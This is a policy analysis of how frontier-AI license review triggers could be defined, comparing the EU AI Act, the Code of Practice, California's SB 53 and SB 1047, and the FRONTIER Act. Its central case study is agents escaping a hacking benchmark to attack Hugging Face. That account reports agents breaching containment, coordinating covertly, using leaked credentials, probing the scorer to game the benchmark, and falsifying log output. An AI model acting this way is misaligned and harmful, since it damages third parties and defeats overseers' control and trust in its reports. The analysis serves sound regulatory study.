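# Defining the serious AI incidents that trigger a license review

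## What a license review trigger is, and the incident that tests every definition

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Laws usually identify such models by the computing power used to train them. A frontier AI license would be a government permission that a developer needs to train or release such a model. Authorities that grant licenses normally keep the power to review them. A license review trigger is a rule that lists the kinds of events after which the authority must consider whether the developer should keep its license, and on what conditions.

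The main difficulty is choosing which events should trigger a review. Under a rule limited to deaths or heavy losses, the authority can reopen a license only after the damage that licensing exists to prevent. But if every malfunction counts, the authority's staff will be tied up with trivial cases and developers can never rely on their licenses. Which problem is worse depends partly on how often small failures come before large ones, and nobody can yet measure that well for AI.

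### Who has proposed a license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that governments would need safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to give regulators visibility into development, and some means of enforcing the standards, and it considered licensing as one such means. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further with a bipartisan framework. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, and developers would have to maintain, among other things, a program for reporting adverse incidents. The framework never became law. Hawley's later bill, summarized in Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), would instead set up a mandatory testing program at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who do not comply.

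The newest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Its main provisions are a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks and a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would also need government authorization to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and could lose it. The sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists model review processes and a "corporate death penalty" for violators but does not mention authorization, so the licensing element is somewhat uncertain. Neither account describes which events, short of a violation, would prompt a review of an authorization.

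No frontier license is in force under US federal law. The Sanders–Casar bill and its rivals were all still proposals on November 18, 2026, when the law firm Crowell & Moring surveyed AI legislation in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force and require developers to report certain incidents, but neither requires permission to train or release a model. It is not established whether any other country has a frontier license, and licensing is best treated as a proposal.

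### Reporting, review and revocation

Arguments about incident rules often go wrong because people confuse three standards. The reporting threshold is the point above which a developer must tell an authority about an event. The review trigger is the point above which the authority reconsiders whether the license should stand. The ground for suspension or revocation is the finding that entitles the authority to take the license away, temporarily or permanently.

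A hypothetical case shows how far apart the thresholds for reporting, review and suspension can be. A licensed developer is testing an unreleased model overnight on a machine that should have no internet connection. The model finds a faulty network setting and downloads a public software manual. An alarm goes off, an engineer stops the run within ten minutes, and the logs show that nothing else went in or out. If the rules require a report whenever a model under test gains unplanned internet access, the developer has to file one. But if a review begins only when a model enters someone else's computer system or a breach goes unnoticed for more than a day, the authority reads and keeps the report but takes no action on the license. Suspension might require a finding that the developer cannot keep its models contained, and one alarm that worked as designed is closer to evidence that it can.

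If this were the developer's fourth such report in a month, the authority might well want a review even though no single event called for one, and the review could still leave the license intact. If a drafter sets a single threshold for both reporting and review, the authority will either hear about too few incidents or review too many.

Bills can also omit the step between incident reporting and emergency action. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report incidents and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring describe nothing between the two. An event that needs more than a report but doesn't justify an emergency order would have no procedure of its own. A review trigger is meant for such events.

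### Harm, failed safeguards and near misses

A harm-based definition triggers a license review only when a listed injury or loss has occurred, while a condition-based definition triggers one when a safeguard has failed or been degraded, even if no one was hurt. The download of the manual meets no harm-based definition that a legislature is likely to write, but it meets many condition-based ones because the network block failed.

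Outsiders can usually check whether a harm-based definition has been met, and few people will dispute a review after a real injury. Condition-based definitions allow an authority to act sooner, but they cover many more events and require someone to have stated beforehand what the safeguard was supposed to do.

Near misses and pending harm are difficult to handle under either approach. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm, but a remaining safeguard or chance prevented it. Pending harm is harm that an event has made possible and that may still follow. The standard example is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nobody is hurt on the day of the theft, but the thief can keep using the copy indefinitely.

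### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.) The attack is a hard case for almost any definition because it hurt nobody physically but involved a long series of failed safeguards and intrusions into other people's systems.

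OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 names two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents and did not intend to release. OpenAI ran both without the safeguards of its public products in order to measure their full ability. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

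The trouble had started two months earlier, in training runs unrelated to Hugging Face's security. The dates below come from OpenAI.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages | OpenAI records no response |
| May 26 | Used a flaw in that service to reach the internet | Around this time an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
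| June 26–27 | Obtained administrator credentials for the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and tightened access |
| July 7–8 | Built a new message board and regained internet access | Cyber evaluations had resumed on July 7 |

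The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had come across it in May and again in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this history as a series of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

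In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct between July 7 and July 13 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for nearly all of this activity. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

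On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials that were lying open on the internet and posted them to the board. By OpenAI's account agents were running their own commands on a Hugging Face production server the next day, and in under 13 hours they went from one such foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By July 13 they had

- run code on 41 production servers and taken full control of at least one machine;
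- collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging;
- downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, part of which they placed in public repositories on the platform.

Agents also used other people's accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted four such accounts on four outside services, and that the agents used one as a relay and another to store data.

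Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack on its systems, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the findings at length. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the intruder reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and that the only customer records it read were operational data about search queries. The company found no effect on other public models, datasets or packages.

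The investigators disagree about why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents already had a way to produce the answers and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence, since Hugging Face had only the traces left on the machines it could reach. On either reading, no human directed the attack. Some agents recorded the problem as they worked. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and noted the goal of solving the task in the same passage.

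### Who found it, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, through its automated monitoring. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken in. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, by its own account as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

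OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, when a monitoring tool picked up odd behavior involving credentials on the company's internal research systems. Agents had targeted those systems as well as Hugging Face. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored externally. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on July 21, eight days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

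The developer learned what its models had done only after the victim had found, contained and publicly disclosed the break-in. If a rule counts days from when a developer becomes aware of an event, the count would have started on July 20 at the latest, and arguably on July 5 or in May, depending on who must be aware, and of what.

### What harm followed

No account of the incident describes a death, an injury or damage to physical property. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and reports no effect on its customers' data or its services. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, but the published accounts do not give the cost. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing there was no malice on OpenAI's part.

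The incident could have gone worse at several points. Agents altered a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed a change to it, but the proposal was closed without reaching any release. They also replaced a trusted software image inside OpenAI with their own, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other process ran it. Both are near misses as defined above, at least if we assume the altered code would have done damage once it spread.

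The attack also left pending harm, some of which later occurred. During the attack, agents had obtained a key that let them forge administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service, and they left copies of the material where other agents could read it. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different research model found that material, used it to regain administrator access, and then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. An authority that had closed its file on July 13, believing the event was over and had hurt nobody, would have closed it too early, six days before agents regained access.

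These facts come mostly from the two companies concerned, and the METR investigation is a partial check on them. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models, but OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. Greenblatt lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security compromise among the questions the team did not examine, and both would matter to a license review. In more than 7% of the transcripts the team studied, agents had falsified some of the output shown in the log. The falsifications the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice, but a reviewer would be relying on logs of this kind.

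California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations have not been tested in court.

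Whether this incident would trigger a review depends heavily on the trigger's wording. Under a harm-based list limited to death, injury and major property damage, nothing in the published accounts would open a review. If the list includes unauthorized access to other people's systems and data, the attack meets it by July 11. A condition-based definition that covers a failed network barrier would have been met on May 26, more than six weeks before agents ran any code at Hugging Face, and again on July 5, when OpenAI's responders saw evidence of an administrator-level compromise. It is less clear that an authority would have used that time well. OpenAI's own engineers saw the July 5 evidence, repaired the service and let testing resume two days later. The broad definition may also trigger too often. If California's figure of 80 is right, and if most of those episodes involved a failed barrier,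 this one developer would have met the definition dozens of times.

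## Defining the trigger by harm: the EU AI Act's serious incident

A drafter who wants a harm-based trigger can start from a definition already in law. The EU AI Act requires certain companies to report each "serious incident" to an authority, and it defines seriousness by the resulting harm. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The Act uses "serious incident" only as a reporting threshold, and whether the definition would also suit a license review is debatable.

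Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Many of these terms are vague or undefined in the Act, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of this. The most detailed official interpretation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025. The Commission wrote it for makers of high-risk products and expressly excluded general-purpose models, but the same definition applies to both. It is unclear whether the Commission has finalized the draft. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply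 from August 2, 2026. At the end of May, the consultation page, European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only the draft.

### What counts as an incident, a cause and a serious harm

The Act does not define "incident". In its draft, the European Commission treats a malfunction as any failure of a system to perform as intended or as its provider has documented, and it declines to draw a strict line between malfunctions and incidents. Its examples include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behavior, so almost any fault satisfies this element.

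The required causal link is also loose. A fault counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it, even if other people's decisions came in between. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the reading, and the wrong treatment hurts the patient. In another, a credit-scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable and the lender refuses a loan. The Commission's one limit is that the company or person using the system must have used it for its intended purpose or misused it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. Proving such a causal chain in a real case is hard.

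That leaves the harm to do most of the filtering, and the word "serious" sets a different bar for each kind.

| Harm | What the Act requires | How the Commission's draft reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Any death | No further test |
| Health | Serious harm | Includes life-threatening injury, even temporary loss of a bodily function, and a condition that requires a hospital stay |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious: for example, an imminent threat to life. Irreversible: for example, physical rebuilding, or the loss of essential records that nobody can reliably restore |
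| Fundamental rights | Any breach of the relevant obligations | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale |
| Property | Serious harm | The property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price |
| Environment | Serious harm | Includes contamination and the disruption of natural ecosystems |

The threshold for harm to health is fairly low, since one hospital admission can meet it, but the threshold for infrastructure disruption is very high. Suppose an AI system causes a three-day regional blackout, and the power comes back with no equipment destroyed and no records lost. The disruption is arguably not irreversible, so although most people would call it serious, it would count only if it hurt someone or did lasting damage of another kind.

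The legislators left the word "serious" out of the fundamental rights criterion, but the Commission has in effect put it back, reasoning that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. A court could still prefer the literal text. The 5% figure for property excludes little, because €60 of damage to a €1,000 machine exceeds it. The loss-of-use test and the other factors on the Commission's list, such as permanence and the effect on people's livelihoods, matter more.

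### Two duties that use the same term

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product safety rules. Typical high-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The classification depends mainly on a system's use, so a frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful.

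Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (Commission guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). This is the duty that matters for frontier developers. It applies however customers use the model, and the company that must report is the one that would hold a license.

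Article 73's starting date is somewhat uncertain. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. In early September, Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gave August 2, 2026 as the date the article takes effect. If the Omnibus also delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, Article 73 will cover few systems until those rules apply, even if it takes effect earlier. These delays do not affect Article 55, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026.

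Article 55 of the Act concerns models, but Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, meaning models built into something that people can use. The Commission acknowledges this mismatch in its draft guidance and refers developers of general-purpose models to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

### The Code of Practice on breaches and stolen weights

Independent experts drafted the Code at the Commission's request, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting said the Code's safety chapter is meant for only about 5 to 15 companies, though they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

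Under Commitment 9 of that chapter, signatories track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Measure 9.3 sorts the incidents into four groups, each with its own deadline. Three groups restate the harms in the Act. The fourth, which has no counterpart in Article 3(49), covers "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by an unauthorized person or by the model itself. Signatories would therefore have to report the theft of a model's weights within days, even if the thief had not yet used them to hurt anyone.

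The Code may not be able to have this effect. Measure 9.3 is a list of deadlines, and it may only set the date for reporting a breach that also leads to a harm listed in the Act. The glossary supports this reading, because where the Code uses a term from Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition "shall prevail" over any competing interpretation. A theft of weights would then count as a serious incident only once someone had used the copy to cause a listed harm. The theft itself does not easily count as harm to property, since the developer still has its copy and can use it as before.

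The broad reading of the Code seems more natural because it fits the Code's purpose better. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk, and a five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights would be nearly useless if it applied only after the thief had injured someone. But a court would probably start from the Act.

The Commission's reporting template of November 4, 2025 does not resolve the matter, because a template can set what a report contains but cannot widen the class of events that the Act makes reportable. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the template as a set of fields that follow Commitment 9 and help a developer show compliance with Article 55(1)(c). The fields cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events,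 the model's role and the developer's response.

The Code also gives near misses a small role. Developers don't have to report them separately, but a serious incident report should include any near-miss data that seem related. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points to three other places where near misses count. The most interesting is Measure 1.3, which requires a developer to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. This is much like a license review, except that the developer conducts it.

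### Was the attack on Hugging Face a serious incident?

The attack of July 2026 is a good test of the definition because the early steps are easy to apply and the later ones are harder. OpenAI's agents were AI systems on any ordinary reading. They left an environment that should have contained them, which is at least unexpected behavior. The causal link is also simple, since no human decision came between the agents and the break-in. A laboratory test without safeguards is arguably not the intended use of a commercial model, but the Commission wrote the intended-use limit with customers' misuse in mind, and here the developer was running the test itself.

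The answer becomes doubtful at the list of harms:

- **Death or injury.** The published accounts describe neither.
- **Critical infrastructure.** It is doubtful that a host of AI models qualifies. Even if it does, Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials, so the disruption was reversible.
- **Property.** Agents ran code on 41 production servers, and a server that its owner must rebuild is out of use in the meantime. Against this, the damage was temporary, the cost is unpublished, and the Commission's draft leaves open whether software and data count as property at all.
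- **Fundamental rights.** EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents read operational records about search queries. If those records identified people in the EU, and if the intrusion involved a breach of data protection obligations, the event might satisfy the literal text. The Commission's large-scale test would probably exclude it.

Under Article 3(49) alone, the attack was probably not a serious incident, and the argument that it was one depends on the rebuilt servers or the search records. Under the broad reading of the Code, it clearly was one, because the agents carried out a cyberattack. The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

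Lawyers and a Commission official also disagree about whether the Act covers the test. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption applies to the testing. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports the official's view that the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and the escape affects the EU market.

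The facts partly support each side. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and under the Code, a version without safeguards counts as part of the same model. But nearly all of the activity came from the research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. Signatories of the Code accept that they should also manage risk during development, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of a statute.

OpenAI reported the attack to the Commission anyway. A Commission spokesman confirmed this on July 23, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. Commission officials then told reporters that both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI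 agent hacks*. The fact that both companies notified the Commission does not settle whether the Act required them to.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, OpenAI filed no report on two other cases from 2026, which suggests that it may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly. In one, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's took over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, and used it as a message board between May 11 and July 2. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). In the other, outside researchers allege that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and looked for a way to exploit a recently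 discovered vulnerability. OpenAI describes the agents' tasks there as harmless and has not been able to confirm the allegation about the vulnerability.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. Hennis writes that OpenAI filed a report about it, but argues that the company may not have been required to, since nobody died, no critical infrastructure stopped and the harm to property was slight at most. The Commission's spokesman, discussing the wiki on September 7, confirmed that he had a report from OpenAI. He may have meant the July report on Hugging Face, which would reconcile the accounts, but he declined to say when the report had arrived.

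### How well a harm-based trigger would work

If a license review depended on Article 3(49), the authority would open few reviews without good reason. If most of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges hurt nobody, a harm-based trigger would have prevented dozens of reviews. Such a trigger is also hard to evade in the clearest cases, such as a death, because relatives, doctors and police can all establish that it happened, however the developer describes its safeguards. A developer could also accept this rule more easily, because it would know that its license would not be reviewed unless its model had done real damage.

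The EU's experience so far suggests that the definition is less clear than its supporters would hope. A death is easy to identify, but it is harder to judge whether harm to property is serious or a breach of rights is large enough to count. Lawyers can argue over whether most of the Hugging Face attack meets the definition, and a company would have much more reason to argue if its license were at stake than if it only had to file a form.

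Timing is the bigger problem. The European Commission's draft lists early warning as the first purpose of incident reporting. A harm-based definition can serve that purpose well for high-risk products, because their harms are numerous and each is small compared with the total. If a diagnostic tool injures a patient in one hospital, a prompt report can protect patients in all the others that use it. A frontier license is meant to prevent much larger harms, and the first of these might be the disaster itself. In 2026, the agents began occupying the German wiki on May 11 and had found a way out of OpenAI's network by May 26. Neither event clearly involved a listed harm. A trigger modeled on Article 3(49) could not have opened a review before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and might not have done so even then.

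Other EU rules can require a report before any damage occurs. Under the NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for essential services, companies must report an incident that has caused severe operational disruption or "is capable of causing" it. The Commission's draft treats a disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident only if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. A licensing statute could borrow the NIS2 wording, but somebody would then have to judge what an event could have led to, and the developer would usually know far more about that than the authority.

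A drafter can avoid most of that guesswork for stolen weights and cyberattacks by listing them as separate triggers. An authority can establish that someone copied weights or broke into a server without estimating what might happen next. The dispute over Measure 9.3 is a reason to list such events in the definition itself, where no one can treat the list as only a schedule of deadlines. The dispute over the research exemption is a reason to say expressly that the definition covers models that a developer is still testing, including those it never plans to release.

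## Adding loss of control to the list of harms: California's SB 53 and later US laws and bills

The EU's definition of a serious incident does not mention loss of control, so a model's escape from its test environment counts only if one of the listed harms follows. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES). The term includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer or the developer loses control of it. OES concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify, most likely because SB 53 counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

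### What developers must report under SB 53

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any one of these events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
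4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The act does not define loss of control, but the term could reasonably mean that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not direct or could not promptly stop.

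The injury need not be serious. A developer has to file a report if its escaped model tampers with a warehouse robot and the robot breaks a worker's wrist. Oddly, the developer probably does not have to file one if the model destroys $900 million worth of data and hurts nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer in the way the act describes.

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about whether property damage counts, probably because the act defines the same term twice. The definition above governs reporting. The other is in a chapter on whistleblowers, which FindLaw reproduces as section 1107 of the state's Labor Code, and it adds property damage or loss to the category on weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the reporting version. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the reporting duty but quotes the phrase "death,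 bodily injury," which appears only in the Labor Code version. The whistleblower definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for the risk of such incidents, but it does not widen the duty to report. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting definition, from May 2026, matches the act as Newsom signed it, so that wording was almost certainly in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

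### How large a catastrophe has to be

Two of the four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

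- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes a few risks, such as those from information that anyone could find in a similar form elsewhere. It covers intangible property, so destroyed data could count toward the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

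The single-incident rule matters for AI agents because developers run many of them at once. A hundred separate intrusions costing $20 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition, unless the state treated them as one incident. The word "materialization" is also somewhat ambiguous. One could argue that a catastrophic risk has materialized when a cyberattack of the feared kind does $300 million of damage. The more natural reading is that the harm has to reach the definition's threshold, and a drafter who wants a lower threshold should state it in the law.

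Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns, partly by limiting certain incident categories to "those that actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). These were probably the categories on model weights and loss of control, since both now require an injury. But the bill became stricter in its threshold for catastrophic risk, which the committee's analysis of an earlier version put at more than 100 deaths, rather than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

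### Why the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold

On August 10, 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his conclusion but not the reasoning for each of the four categories. That reasoning is easy to reconstruct for three of them.

Even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights, the category for model weights would also require a death or an injury, and no account of the attack describes either.

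The agents' conduct fits the definition of a catastrophe in two ways, since they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage falls short of the threshold. Because no one was injured, the attack would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests that Hugging Face's repairs cost anywhere near that.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. The category fails only because nobody was hurt.

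**Deception.** This category is harder to apply. Agents falsified some of the output in their own logs, which could count as a deceptive technique against OpenAI's monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skill.

The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arguably it did, because agents that can break into a company's production servers are more dangerous if their developer can't trust the logs. But the METR investigators saw only small and obvious falsifications. The act also ties the added risk to the deception, so an alarming attack is not enough on its own. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the state should have publicly explained its reasoning on this category. Snow spoke about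 two weeks before METR published its findings on the falsified logs, so he may not have known about them.

An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This describes the law fairly, but the attack was also a loss of control, which the legislature had specifically named. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the other 2026 incidents either, including the takeover of the German wiki and the intrusions by models from Anthropic and Meta.

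When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on more general law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the claims as unfair competition and public nuisance. A state can therefore act against a developer even when its incident definition fails, but California took four months after the attack to do so.

### The broader definition that Newsom vetoed

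State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a broader definition first. His SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the term "artificial intelligence safety incident" for an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Critical harms were disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill listed the ways in which an event could raise that risk, which were roughly

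- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
- the theft or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or enable a critical harm.

An incident could count under SB 1047 even if nobody was hurt. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because there were several ways to trigger it. He wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, so he isn't neutral, but he is probably right. The agents acted in ways that no user had requested, and the controls meant to contain them failed badly.

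OpenAI could still have reasonably argued that an escape often reveals a danger without increasing it. The research model was presumably about as capable of attacking a company on July 6 as on July 14, and only people's knowledge of that capability had changed. On a strict reading, the attack increased the risk of a critical harm only through what it left behind, such as stolen credentials and the material that later agents used to regain access. SB 53's deception category avoids this problem because it requires behavior that *demonstrates* a higher risk. A drafter who prefers SB 1047's approach should also use "demonstrates".

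SB 1047's approach also requires someone to estimate how much an event changed the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The developer would normally make this estimate first, and would have an interest in keeping it low. SB 53's injury requirement removes most of that guesswork, but it misses events that injure no one.

### The FRONTIER Act and other later texts

The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) broadens SB 53's definition with a small change in wording. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. *The FRONTIER Act* copies SB 53's term and its four categories almost word for word, but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and "loss of control of such model" both count, regardless of the consequences.

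*Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an analysis from the Canary Institute, reads this to mean that a developer would have to report any model that breaks out of its testing environment. At least one of the bill's supporters seems to have wanted that. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin describes the escape of OpenAI's models as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists loss of control without explaining it. The Canary Institute wants Congress to define the term so that it clearly covers any breakout from a testing environment.

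The table compares how the three definitions treat the cases that matter most for a license.

| Definition | Someone steals weights, but nobody is hurt | A developer loses control, but nobody is hurt | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Counts if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm | Counts on the same condition | Probably counts |
| SB 53 (in force) | Counts only as part of a catastrophe costing more than $1 billion | Counts only in such a catastrophe, or if the model's deception meets the fourth category | Does not count, according to OES |
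| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Counts | Counts | Counts |

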